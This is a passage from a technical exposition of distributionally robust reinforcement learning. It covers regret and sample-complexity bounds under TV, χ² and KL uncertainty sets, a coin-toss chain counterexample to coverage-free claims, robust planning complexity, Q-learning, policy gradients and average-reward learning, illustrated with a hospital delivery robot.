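max over η ≥ min V of { E_q[min(V, η)] − ρ(η − min V) }

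For the χ² ball, it equals

max over η of { E_q[min(V, η)] − √(ρ · Var_q[min(V, η)]) }

and for the KL ball

max over η > 0 of { −η ln E_q[exp(−V/η)] − ηρ }

Suppose the lift is free with nominal probability 0.6, and a free lift is worth 0.9 and a busy one 0.5. With a TV ball of radius 0.2, the maximum is at η = 0.9, and the worst-case expected value is 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.66. Corridor 2 had the same value when the probability of a free lift lay in [0.4, 0.8].

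The dual forms are useful because their expectations and variances involve only q, which the learner can estimate from training data. The exception is min V in the TV formula, which is the lowest value of any state, including states that training never reaches. If a broken lift is possible and worth 0, the result drops to 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.56, even if no lift ever breaks in the simulator. If the minimal value vanishes, this unknown term is zero.

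In the KL formula, the exponential heavily weights the worst outcomes, which may be rare. The analyses therefore also assume that every nominal transition probability is either zero or greater than some P_min.

### Where the visitation ratio enters the proof

The bonuses make the computed values optimistic, so the regret of an episode is at most the computed value of the policy minus its robust value. This difference is at most about twice the sum of the bonuses along a trajectory from the worst-case model, but the counts n grow with visits in the nominal model.

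Suppose the bonus is b/√n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the bonuses over T episodes add up to at most

b · √(HT) · √(expected sum of 1/n in the worst case)

The sum of 1/n in the worst case is at most C times the same sum in the nominal model. The nominal sum is of order HSA log T, because each combination of step, state and action contributes at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, with one term per visit. The regret is therefore of order bH√(CSAT), up to logarithmic factors. For the TV ball, He and colleagues use b of order HS, which gives √(CH⁴S³AT).

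He and colleagues show that, with fail states and a TV ball, nature never makes a transition to any state other than a fail state more likely than it is in the nominal model. In effect, C is 1 for all states where decisions matter. Lu and colleagues also use a more precise bonus, whose main term depends on the estimated variance of the next state's value instead of its largest possible value. To estimate that variance, their algorithm keeps a pessimistic estimate of every value alongside the optimistic one.

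A larger TV ball can even make learning easier. From any state, nature can send the learner to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state lasts only about 1/ρ steps. Lu and colleagues prove that the robust values of two states differ by at most

(1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ

which is never more than the smaller of H and 1/ρ. With 30 steps and ρ = 0.2, the largest difference is about 5 instead of 30, and smaller differences are easier to estimate.

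### The regret bounds

The table lists the main bounds for finite state spaces, omitting constants, logarithms and terms that do not grow with T. S is the number of states per step. OPROVI-TV is the algorithm of Lu and colleagues, and ORBIT is that of He and colleagues. ORVIT comes from *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* by Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025). The last column uses H = 5, S = 10, A = 2, ρ = 0.2 and P_min = 0.01.

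| Algorithm | Ball | Assumptions | Regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPROVI-TV | TV | Vanishing minimal value | √(min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SAT) | 50 √T |
| ORBIT | TV | Bounded C | √(CH⁴S³AT) | 1,118 √(CT) |
| ORBIT | χ² | Bounded C | (1 + √ρ) √(CH⁴S³AT) | 1,618 √(CT) |
| ORBIT | KL | Bounded C, P_min | (1 + H√S/(ρP_min)) √(CH²SAT) | 177,000 √(CT) |
| ORVIT | χ² | None stated | √((1 + ρ)H⁴SAT) | 122 √T |
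| ORVIT | KL | P_min | exp(H²) √(H⁴SAT/(P_min ρ²)) | 4 × 10¹⁴ √T |

Regret in this example is at most 5 per episode. The bound for OPROVI-TV improves on that limit after about 100 episodes. The bound for ORBIT, even if C = 1, does so only after about 50,000 episodes with the TV ball and more than a billion with the KL ball.

When ρ = 0, the bound for OPROVI-TV becomes √(H³SAT), which is optimal for ordinary MDPs up to logarithmic factors. For larger ρ, it has the same form as the known lower bound for learners that can query a simulator at any state and action.

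He and colleagues prove that regret of order √(CT) is unavoidable for all three balls, so ORBIT's dependence on C and T is optimal. In their hard instances, an important decision occurs in a state that the learner rarely reaches in training but often reaches under the worst-case model. The lower bound does not contain H, S or A, so smaller powers of these may be possible. In a small simulation with a TV ball, they increased C by making some states rarer in training, and the policy learned in a fixed number of episodes fell further behind the optimal one.

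He and colleagues also study a version without a ball, which allows any distribution but adds β times its divergence from q to the learner's expected value. For KL, the minimum of this sum is −β ln E_q[exp(−V/β)], so there is no maximum left to compute, and the analysis doesn't need P_min. However, the regret bound gains a factor of exp(H/β), which is about 148 for H = 5 and β = 1.

### A chain of coin tosses

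C does not appear in the two ORVIT bounds. The 2026 conference version, *ORVIT* by Ghosh, Atia and Wang, states the same bounds. Ghosh and colleagues argue that χ² and KL balls avoid the problem of rarely visited states, since nature cannot add outcomes that are impossible under the nominal model. But rare outcomes can cause as much trouble as impossible ones, for example in a chain of coin tosses.

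Suppose the robot passes n junctions. At each one, a fair coin toss decides whether it leaves for a ward and earns 1 or continues. After the last junction it must choose between two doors, which lead to a reward of 1 with nominal probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The robot does not know which door is better. With a χ² ball of radius 1, the worst-case model makes the robot continue every time, since 0.5 + √(1 × 0.25) = 1, and reduces the doors' success probabilities to 0.6 and 0. The robust value of a policy is therefore 0.6 if it picks the better door and 0 otherwise.

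In training, the robot reaches the doors with probability 2^(−n), so C is 2ⁿ. For n = 30, it sees them about once in a billion episodes. Until then, it can only guess, and in one of the two versions it loses at least 0.3 per episode on average. After 2ⁿ episodes, its regret is of order 2ⁿ. This MDP needs only four states and two actions, so the ORVIT bound for the χ² ball would limit the regret to 2^(n/2) times a polynomial in n. For long chains, the actual regret exceeds that limit, so the bound can't hold without some assumption about coverage.

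The proof mishandles the gap between the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. It drops the pessimistic estimate from one difference, which leaves a term with a positive mean at every step, and then applies Azuma's inequality as if this mean were zero.

The KL bound for ORVIT is consistent with the chain because its factor of exp(H²) is far larger than 2ᴴ. But at five steps, exp(H²) is already about 7 × 10¹⁰, so the bound has no practical value.

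Ghosh and colleagues also give lower bounds that would make their results nearly optimal. For the χ² ball, the lower bound has the same form as the upper bound, but the hard instances each have only three states, so they cannot justify a factor that grows with S. For the KL ball, the lower bound has 1 − P_min where the upper bound has P_min, so the two are far apart when P_min is small. The lower bound of order √(CT) is therefore a safer guide to what is achievable with either ball.

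### Linear models and other function approximation

All the bounds in the table grow with the number of states. Assuming a linear structure is one way to avoid this. Each state-action pair has d known features, which are non-negative and add up to 1, and its next-state distribution is a mixture of d unknown basic distributions weighted by those features. For the hospital robot, each corridor might be a known mixture of a few types of floor and traffic. Nature perturbs each basic distribution within its own ball, so a change in one type of traffic affects every corridor that contains it.

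Liu, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study this model with TV balls and a fail-state assumption. The regret of Liu and colleagues' algorithm is of order

dH · min{H, 1/ρ} · √T

up to logarithms. Neither S nor A appears, and a larger radius again reduces the bound. According to Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, the best lower bound is smaller by a factor of only √H.

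Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, propose the algorithm RFL-φ for value functions without linear structure, such as neural networks. It fits one function to the robust values and another to the dual variables, to avoid solving a separate maximisation for every state and action. It keeps all value functions that nearly satisfy the robust Bellman equation on the training data, and follows the most optimistic one.

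The regret bound for RFL-φ grows as √(dT), where d is now the robust Bellman–Eluder dimension. This is roughly the length of the longest sequence of training distributions in which each can reveal an error that the earlier ones did not. Ghosh and colleagues presented the result in *Online Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* at a conference in July 2026, and state that it needs no coverage assumption.

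The chain of coin tosses contradicts this too. With four states and two actions, the dimension is at most of order 8, yet the robot needs about 2ⁿ episodes to learn which door is better. The dimension describes errors in the states that training visits, which can differ from the worst-case states that determine the regret. A small dimension is therefore not enough without a bound on C or some other guarantee that training reaches those worst-case states. The same researchers' 2026 work on games uses a different coefficient, meant to account for the mismatch between training data and worst-case evaluation.

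Optimistic robust value iteration also extends to several agents. However, *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret in this setting must grow at least as the square root of T times the number of joint actions, even without support shift.

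## Computing a robust policy from a simulator or logged data

A robot that must win 30 coin tosses in a row to reach two doors will reach them about once in a billion runs. If the simulator can start at any state, the robot can try both doors immediately, and exploration is no longer a problem. It still has to estimate the transition set from samples and compute a good policy for that set. Most results on these two tasks concern discounted rewards, where 1/(1 − γ) serves as the effective episode length.

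### Why value iteration converges

Value iteration starts with any guess at the states' values and repeatedly replaces it with the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state. Let p be the worst distribution for W at some state and action. Nature could use p against V as well, so

min over p′ of E_p′[V] ≤ E_p[V] ≤ E_p[W] + d

and the right-hand side is the worst-case expectation of W plus d. The same holds with V and W exchanged, so the two worst-case expectations differ by at most d. Discounting reduces this to γd, and neither adding the same reward to both nor maximising over actions can increase it.

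Each pass therefore multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ. This holds when one of the guesses is the true solution, so the error shrinks geometrically. With rewards between 0 and 1 and an initial guess of 0, the error is at most γᵗ/(1 − γ) after t passes. This bound falls below 0.01 after 66 passes for γ = 0.9 and after 917 for γ = 0.99.

Suppose the hospital robot is either on schedule or delayed, and γ = 0.5. When the robot is on schedule, taking the fast corridor gives a reward of 1 and keeps it on schedule with a probability in [0.4, 0.8]. Taking the slow corridor gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps it on schedule with probability exactly 0.7. A delayed robot receives no reward and gets back on schedule with a probability in [0.5, 0.9].

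| Pass | Fast corridor | Slow corridor | Value on schedule | Value delayed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.325 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Limit | 1.45 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

From the second pass on, the robot prefers the slow corridor, whereas a planner using the interval midpoints would take the fast one.

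### Exact solutions and coupled sets

Unlike value iteration, which only approximates the values, policy iteration can find them exactly. It computes the robust value of the current policy, switches every state to the best action under those values, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Computing a policy's robust value is itself a decision problem, in which only nature acts, choosing from infinitely many distributions.

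Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, proved the first strongly polynomial bound for a ball-shaped transition set. "Strongly polynomial" means that the number of arithmetic steps depends on the number of states and actions but not on how many digits the probabilities have. The bound holds for a fixed discount factor and balls that limit the change in each probability. A 2021 paper had claimed polynomial time for such balls, but its argument converted the problem into a game where nature has one action for every corner of the transition set, and the number of corners can be exponential.

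In May 2026, Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, extended the result to TV balls. They also showed that the outer loop of policy iteration needs at most about

SA · ln(1/(1 − γ)) / ln(1/γ)

rounds for any compact set that is rectangular by state-action pair. For 10 states, 2 actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 440. Euclidean balls are harder to handle exactly, because the worst case involves square roots. Deciding whether a robust value exceeds a threshold is then at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds an integer, a problem for which nobody had found a polynomial-time algorithm since 1976. Value iteration is still fast if an approximate answer is enough.

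The time needed for planning also depends on the discount factor γ. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies transition sets described by linear inequalities. With rectangularity by state-action pair, policy iteration takes polynomial time for a fixed γ. If γ is part of the input, a polynomial-time algorithm would also solve parity games, which are games on graphs whose complexity is a long-standing open question. For sets that are rectangular only by state, Pérez proves that polynomial memory is enough, but the running time could still be exponential. Approximate planning is easier for these sets too. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reduces each Bellman update to a few projection problems for a broad class of them.

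Without rectangularity the problem is NP-hard in general, but some coupled sets remain tractable. The r-rectangular sets in Grand-Clément's notes have the same structure as the linear models with d features, in which nature perturbs each basic distribution separately. A basic distribution may affect many states, but the choice with the lowest expected next value is the worst for all of them, so there is no trade-off between states. For more general sets, *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses noisy gradient steps to search for the worst case of a given policy. The search converges in expectation to the global minimum, though NP-hardness makes it unlikely that any such method is fast on every instance.

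### How many samples a simulator must supply

The standard method draws N next states for each state-action pair, places a ball of radius ρ around the observed frequencies and runs value iteration. Its sample complexity is the total number of draws, NSA, needed for a policy whose robust value is within ε of the best in every state, with high probability. An ordinary MDP requires about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

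draws, apart from logarithmic factors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for TV balls and small ε the requirement is

SA / ((1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, ρ} · ε²)

which is never larger. For χ² balls, their upper bound was of order

SA (1 + ρ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Later work has narrowed the range. In *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) give the current χ² bounds as multiples of the ordinary requirement. The lower bound multiplies it by 1 + ρ/(1 − γ), and the upper bound by 1 + max{ρ, √ρ}/(1 − γ). They also prove new bounds for KL balls, which depend on the smallest positive transition probability, P_min. The table gives the number of draws as a multiple of SA/ε² for γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 and P_min = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

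| Ball | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary MDP) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| TV | 500 | 500 |
| χ² | 3,000 | 5,500 |
| KL | 2,400 | 50,000 |

For very large KL balls, the learner only needs to know which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are. Making an outcome of nominal probability q certain requires a divergence of ln(1/q), so once ρ reaches ln(1/P_min), which is 4.6 here, nature can force any possible outcome. Wang and colleagues show that learning which outcomes are possible takes on the order of SA/P_min draws, whatever the value of ε.

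### Why TV balls are cheap and χ² balls expensive

A two-state example is enough to reproduce these formulas. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step, and in the simulator the robot never leaves it. The bad state gives no reward, and the robot must estimate how likely each action is to move it to the good state. Learning is hardest when the worst-case probability of that move is about 1 − γ, or 0.1 for γ = 0.9.

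Suppose the worst-case chance of escape is 0.1. In an ordinary MDP, the simulator's chance is also 0.1, and a single draw has a variance of about 1 − γ. With a TV or χ² ball of radius ρ = 0.2, the simulator's chance must be about 0.3 for the worst case to be 0.1. The variance is then of order ρ, so the data are noisier with either ball.

The balls differ in what happens in the good state. A χ² ball doesn't let nature move the robot out of it, because the simulator never does. The good state is therefore worth about 1/(1 − γ) more than the bad one. In a TV ball the gap is only about 1/ρ, for the same reason as in episodic problems. An error of Δ in the escape probability changes the value of the bad state by about Δ · gap/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to ε gives

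N ≈ variance · gap² / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

| Ball | Variance | Gap | Draws per pair, times ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − γ | 1/(1 − γ) | 1/(1 − γ)³ |
| TV, ρ above 1 − γ | ρ | 1/ρ | 1/(ρ(1 − γ)²) |
| χ², ρ between 1 − γ and 1 | ρ | 1/(1 − γ) | ρ/(1 − γ)⁴ |

For TV balls in general, Shi and colleagues prove a discounted version of Lu and colleagues' bound, showing that this gap is at most 1/(γ · max{1 − γ, ρ}).

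*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) adds that the χ² worst case is a strongly nonlinear function of the simulator's probabilities. With ρ = 1, a failure probability of 0.01 becomes 0.11 in the worst case. If the learner estimates that probability as 0.02, it computes a worst case of 0.16, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.05. In a TV ball, the error would still be 0.01.

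All these bounds grow with the number of states, because the policy must be good in every state. The algorithm in *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) plans only for the current state. It samples C next states for each action, repeats this from each of those states down to a fixed depth, and then computes robust values from the deepest states back to the current one. For TV balls with a fail state, neither C nor the depth depends on the number of states, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the depth. With two actions, γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, the theorem requires about 10¹⁹⁵ samples. In tests on two benchmark problems with misspecified dynamics, the algorithm still had far fewer catastrophic failures than its non-robust counterpart.

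### Logged data

A hospital may have records of past deliveries but no simulator. Shi and colleagues model such a log as independent transitions, in which each state-action pair appears with some fixed frequency. Their coverage condition is that the lowest of these frequencies, μ_min, is positive. The bounds for a simulator then carry over with 1/μ_min in place of SA. For TV balls, the log must contain about

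1 / (μ_min · (1 − γ)² · max{1 − γ, ρ} · ε²)

transitions, and a matching lower bound shows that this is optimal up to logarithms.

The frequencies add up to 1, so 1/μ_min is at least SA. With 10 states and 2 actions, an even log has μ_min = 1/20. If staff sent the robot down one corridor in only 0.1% of the records, the log has to be 50 times as long as an even one. The condition also covers states that are rarely or never reached under the nominal model, such as the bad state in Lu and colleagues' example of support shift. A log of ordinary operations may well lack such states, and more data of the same kind would not help.

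### Robust Q-learning

The methods so far store an estimate of every transition probability. Q-learning stores only a value Q(s, a) for each state-action pair and adjusts it after each transition. Wang and Zou introduced a robust version in 2021 for contamination sets, in which nature replaces the nominal distribution with one of its own choice with probability ρ. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the learner sets

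Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ(1 − ρ) V(s′) + γρ · min V ]

where V(s) is the highest Q-value in s, min V is its lowest value over all states, and α is a step size that shrinks over time.

The average of the bracket equals the right-hand side of the robust Bellman equation. In the lift example, the lift is free with probability 0.6, a free lift is worth 0.9 and a busy one 0.5, and we assume no state is worth less than 0.5. With ρ = 0.2 and no discounting, the robot records 0.82 after a free lift and 0.5 after a busy one. The average is 0.692, which is also the worst-case value 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.5. Since the operator is a contraction, these noisy updates converge to the robust values, provided the data keep covering every state-action pair. Wang and colleagues cite a sample-complexity bound of order SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²) for contamination sets, so the error ε shrinks as one over the square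 root of the number of samples.

The same idea fails for a KL ball, whose dual form is the maximum over η of

−η ln E_q[exp(−V/η)] − ηρ

If the learner replaces the expectation with a single sample s′, this becomes V(s′) − ηρ. Its maximum is V(s′), at η = 0, so averaging over many samples gives the ordinary expected value, with no robustness. Algorithms for KL balls therefore draw several next states for each update. Of the bounds Wang and colleagues list for these algorithms, the weakest is of order SA/(P_min⁶(1 − γ)⁵ε²) and the best is of order SA/(P_min(1 − γ)⁵ε²). With γ = 0.9 and P_min = 0.01, these are 10¹⁷ and 10⁷ times SA/ε², both far above the 50,000 for value iteration on estimated balls.

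### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods change the policy directly, in small steps that increase its value. For a fixed transition model, the derivative of the total reward with respect to the probability π(a | s) is

d(s) · Q(s, a)

where d(s) is the expected discounted number of visits to s. In a robust MDP, both factors have to come from the worst-case model for the current policy. After each step, the learner projects the result back onto the set of valid policies.

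The worst-case model can change abruptly when the policy changes slightly, and at that point the guaranteed payoff has no gradient. In matching pennies, the guaranteed payoff rises with slope +1 until the probability of heads is 1/2, then falls with slope −1, so steps of a fixed size repeatedly overshoot the best policy. Gradually reducing the step size solves this problem.

Estimating d(s) from nominal data is harder. In the chain of coin tosses, for example, the gradient depends heavily on what the robot does at the doors, which it rarely reaches in training. One early method used robust values for Q but kept the nominal model's visit counts. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recounts the objection that, because the worst-case model depends on the policy, this method's steps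 do not follow the gradient of the robust value and have no convergence guarantee. For balls defined by a norm, *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) computes the worst-case model and its visit counts from the nominal model and the robust values, which requires an estimate of the nominal transition probabilities.

For sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, the learner can avoid visit counts. Li, Lan and Zhao analysed one such method in 2022. In its best-known form, each round multiplies π(a | s) by exp(λQ(s, a)) in every state and rescales, where Q is the robust value of the action under the current policy. When λ is very large, essentially all the probability goes to the action with the highest Q. This matches policy iteration, in which each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If λ grows at a suitable rate and the Q-values are exact,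 the method needs on the order of ln(1/ε) rounds to reach an accuracy of ε. If the Q-values are estimated from nominal data, it needs on the order of 1/ε² samples.

Safety constraints, such as a worst-case limit on collisions, further complicate planning. In an ordinary MDP, a planner can add a penalty for collisions to the reward and adjust it until the limit holds. This relies on strong duality, and Ma and colleagues construct a two-state robust MDP where strong duality fails. Their algorithm works with the constraints directly and converges to an approximately optimal policy that approximately satisfies them.

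### Converting regret into sample complexity

A sample-complexity bound concerns only the final policy, while regret adds up the shortfall of every policy used along the way. When regret measures robust value, Lu and colleagues convert it with a standard argument. Run the algorithm for T episodes and pick one of its T policies at random. The expected shortfall of that policy is the regret divided by T. If regret is at most c√T, the shortfall is at most ε after c²/ε² episodes. Their own regret bound therefore gives a sample complexity of order

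min{H, 1/ρ} · H²SA / ε²

episodes. With 5 steps, 10 states, 2 actions and ρ = 0.2, c is 50, and a shortfall of 0.5 takes about 10,000 episodes.

Converting a guarantee on the policy's shortfall back into a regret bound gives a weaker bound. A learner can explore for n episodes, compute a policy with a shortfall of c/√n and use it from then on. Its regret is at most about Hn + cT/√n, which is of order T^(2/3) for the best n. With the same numbers and a million episodes, this is about 440,000, compared with 50,000 for the original algorithm. A guarantee that relies on a simulator may not convert at all. In Lu and colleagues' example of support shift, a few simulator queries in the bad state are enough to find the right action, but a learner that has to reach that state by itself has linear regret.

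Low regret against an adversary also does not guarantee a good final policy. In matching pennies, suppose the opponent shows tails in every training round. A learner who always shows tails wins every round, and its Nash-value regret is −T/2. But that policy loses every round to an opponent who switches to heads. The averaging argument needs a fixed measure of each policy, such as its robust value. Rewards collected against an adversary are not such a measure, because they also depend on what the adversary did.

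## Learning without episodes, long-run average reward and traps

Almost all the regret bounds so far rely on resets. In an episodic MDP, the robot returns to its starting point after H steps, so a mistake can't reduce its reward after the episode ends. A robot that works in one hospital for years is not reset in this way. Its natural objective is the long-run average reward per step, and a single mistake can lower that average permanently.

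### A first move that the robot cannot undo

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give an example with only three states and two actions in which learning is impossible. In hospital terms, the robot starts in a room with two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a ward where it earns 1 per step forever, the other to an empty wing where it earns 0 forever. The two possible kernels (complete lists of transition probabilities) differ in which door leads to the ward.

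If the robot picks the right door with probability x, its expected reward over T steps is (T − 1)x, since the first step earns nothing. A planner who knew the kernel would average 1 per step in the long run, so the robot's regret is T − (T − 1)x. However the robot divides its probability between the doors, x is at most 1/2 under at least one of the kernels, and its regret there is more than T/2. After one step the robot knows which door was right but can no longer use that information. With resets, it would lose at most one episode's reward and choose correctly in every later episode.

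A weaker benchmark does not always help. A model that allows both destinations for both doors has a maximin value of 0, so no robot has positive maximin regret against it. But if the class contains each kernel as a separate model, both models have a long-run value of 1, and no robot can have low regret against both.

### Weak communication

The usual way to exclude traps is to assume weak communication. A kernel is weakly communicating if it has a core of states where some policy leads from any core state to any other, and if the learner eventually leaves every state outside the core for good, whatever it does. The ward and the empty wing violate this condition because the robot can stay in either forever but can't get from one to the other. A set of kernels is weakly communicating if every kernel in it is, and the core may differ from kernel to kernel.

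A bad policy can get stuck even when there are no traps. Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, give the example of one server and two queues, each with room for two customers. If the server always serves queue 1, queue 1 ends up empty and queue 2 full. If it always serves queue 2, the reverse happens. Neither outcome is a trap, since the server can switch queues at any time.

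Under a weakly communicating kernel p, the best long-run average reward α_p is the same from every starting state. Some states are still better to be in than others, and the average-reward Bellman equation measures by how much:

v(s) + α_p = maxₐ { r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) }

Here v(s) is the bias of state s, and only differences in bias matter. The span is the highest bias minus the lowest. It is roughly the reward a learner loses, over its whole future, by starting in the worst state instead of the best.

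### Why low regret implies robust optimality

Suppose nature picks one kernel p from a set P before the first step and never changes it. The regret under p is Tα_p minus the learner's expected reward. Because the benchmark is each kernel's own optimum, this is a form of hindsight regret and is more demanding than regret against the worst case over P.

For a set P of kernels, a policy's robust value is its lowest long-run average reward under any kernel in the set. Wang and Si prove that any policy with sublinear regret under every kernel in P has the highest possible robust value, and that this value is the infimum of α_p over P. The result does not require P to be rectangular, convex or closed.

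The proof is short. For every p in P, a policy's robust value is at most its average reward under p, which is at most α_p. So no policy has a robust value above the infimum of α_p over P. This is weak duality, the principle that a player never gains by moving first. If a policy has sublinear regret, its regret divided by T goes to zero, so it earns an average of α_p under every p. Its robust value therefore equals the infimum.

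In the room with two doors, no policy has sublinear regret under both kernels. The best robust value is 1/2, achieved by choosing a door with a coin toss, while α_p is 1 under both kernels.

The theorem lets the learner avoid robust planning, which is NP-hard in general for non-rectangular sets. If a single crowding level governs two junctions, the learner only has to learn to act well under the actual level and doesn't have to work out which level would be worst overall.

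### From high probability to expected regret

To apply the theorem, one needs a policy whose expected regret is sublinear as T grows. Many algorithms for weakly communicating MDPs instead guarantee low regret with high probability, sometimes for a horizon fixed in advance. For example, Zhang and Xie's algorithm UCB-AVG has regret of order

span · √T · log(T/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, if we ignore factors of S and A.

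Wang and Si convert a high-probability regret bound into a bound on expected regret in two steps. Regret over T steps can't exceed T, so a failure of probability δ adds at most δT to the expected regret. With δ = 1/√T, the added regret is at most √T, or 100 for 10,000 steps. The learner then runs the algorithm in blocks, each twice as long as the one before, and discards all its data at the start of each block. The regret bounds for the blocks form a geometric series, so the restarts increase the total by only a constant factor. If T falls partway through a block, the correction is at most the span.

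Weak communication is essential here because each block begins in the state where the last one ended. It makes α_p the same from every state, so the learner can still reach the benchmark from there. In the room with two doors, which is not weakly communicating, the robot would begin its second block already locked in the ward or the empty wing.

### A nature that changes its choice

Nature is a weaker opponent when it must keep the same kernel than when it can choose again at every step. In matching pennies, if nature must always show the same face, the learner knows that face after the first round. Wang and Si's 2025 paper contains a similar example with long-run average reward, where the learner can guarantee 1/2 per step if nature chooses once, but only 0 if nature chooses again at every visit without seeing the learner's move.

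As in matching pennies, the difference disappears if nature may also fix an even mixture of its two options. Adding mixtures is not enough for sets that are not rectangular. In the crowding example, nature can do more harm by changing the level between junctions than by fixing any one level, and the theorem on sublinear regret gives no guarantee against this.

### Losses on the way to the optimum

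A total loss that grows more slowly than the number of steps T does not change the long-run average reward. For example, take a problem with one state and two actions, with rewards of 0 and 1. A policy that takes the action with reward 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on still averages 1 in the long run, but it has lost 1,000 after a million steps, and the loss keeps growing.

To measure such losses, Wang and Si (2026) define the transient value of a policy. Let α* be the lowest α_p in P. If P is compact and weakly communicating, some worst-case kernel p* attains it. The transient value is

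inf over p of liminf as T → ∞ of E_p[ Σₜ (rₜ − α*) ]

where the sum runs over the first T steps. No policy can have a transient value above the span for p*, but a policy can be optimal in the long run and have a transient value of −∞.

This happens to any learner whose regret under p* grows as √T. Regret under kernels with a higher optimum matters much less. If α* = 0.5, α_p = 0.6 and the regret under p is 10√T, the learner's total reward under p reaches α*T after 10,000 steps and exceeds it from then on. A policy can therefore avoid unbounded losses if it does especially well under p*.

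Wang and Si's policy assumes that p* is the true kernel until the data refute it. It works in epochs, and epoch j lasts 2ʲ steps:

1. Follow a stationary policy that is optimal for p*.
2. After each transition, compute a likelihood ratio Λ. The numerator is the probability of the transitions seen in this epoch, averaged over a prior on all transition matrices, and the denominator is their probability under p*.
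3. If Λ reaches 1/δⱼ, or if a transition occurs that is impossible under p*, switch to a learning algorithm with sublinear regret until the epoch ends.

The threshold uses δⱼ = 2^(−ζj), where the user chooses ζ > 1.

Λ behaves like the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets against p*. If p* is the true kernel, the bettor's expected wealth never grows, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δⱼ is at most δⱼ. A false alarm in epoch j costs at most 2ʲ, and the expected cost of all false alarms is at most the sum of 2ʲδⱼ, which is 1/(2^(ζ−1) − 1). As long as no alarm interrupts it, the optimal policy for p* falls short of α* by at most the span in total, however long it runs. Allowing for interruptions, Wang and Si show that the transient value is at least

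− (2^ζ / (2^ζ − 1)) · span − 1/(2^(ζ−1) − 1)

For a span of 2 and ζ = 2, the loss is at most about 3.7. A larger ζ lowers this bound but makes the test slower to reject p* when p* is wrong. The delay in epoch j is of order ζj, so the delays add up to order (log T)², while the learner's surplus over α* grows in proportion to T.

The proof requires p* to be unique, and either the policy for p* must keep returning to every state under p*, or the policy's long-run transitions must differ under every other kernel in P. Finding p* may also take a lot of computation. Because the definition takes the limit for each kernel separately, it can hide large temporary losses. A kernel very close to p* can go undetected for a long time, and the robot may lose far more than 3.7 before its surplus appears.

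### Average reward in rectangular sets

When the transition set is rectangular by state, a planner can handle a nature that changes its choice at every step. The robust version of the average-reward Bellman equation is

u(s) + α = maxₓ min { Σₐ x(a) [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | a) u(s′) ] : p ∈ P(s) }

Wang and Si (2025) prove that if this equation has a solution, α is the best average a learner can guarantee from any starting state, even if nature's choices can depend on the whole history. A stationary policy then achieves α.

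They also show that a solution exists exactly when the gap between the discounted robust values of different states stays bounded as γ approaches 1. The locked doors violate this condition because the ward is worth 1/(1 − γ) more than the empty wing, a gap of 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. Compact convex sets satisfy it if they are weakly communicating. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) covers sets where the best average depends on the starting state, and replaces the single number α with one per state.

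When the equation has no solution, stationary policies can fail badly. Wang and Si describe a counterexample from *Beyond discounted returns* (Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille, 2023) that adapts an old game called the Big Match. In each round, nature picks 0 or 1 and the learner guesses which. A guess of 0 earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the game continues. The first time the learner guesses 1, it earns 1 in every round from then on if the guess is right, and 0 in every round if it is wrong.

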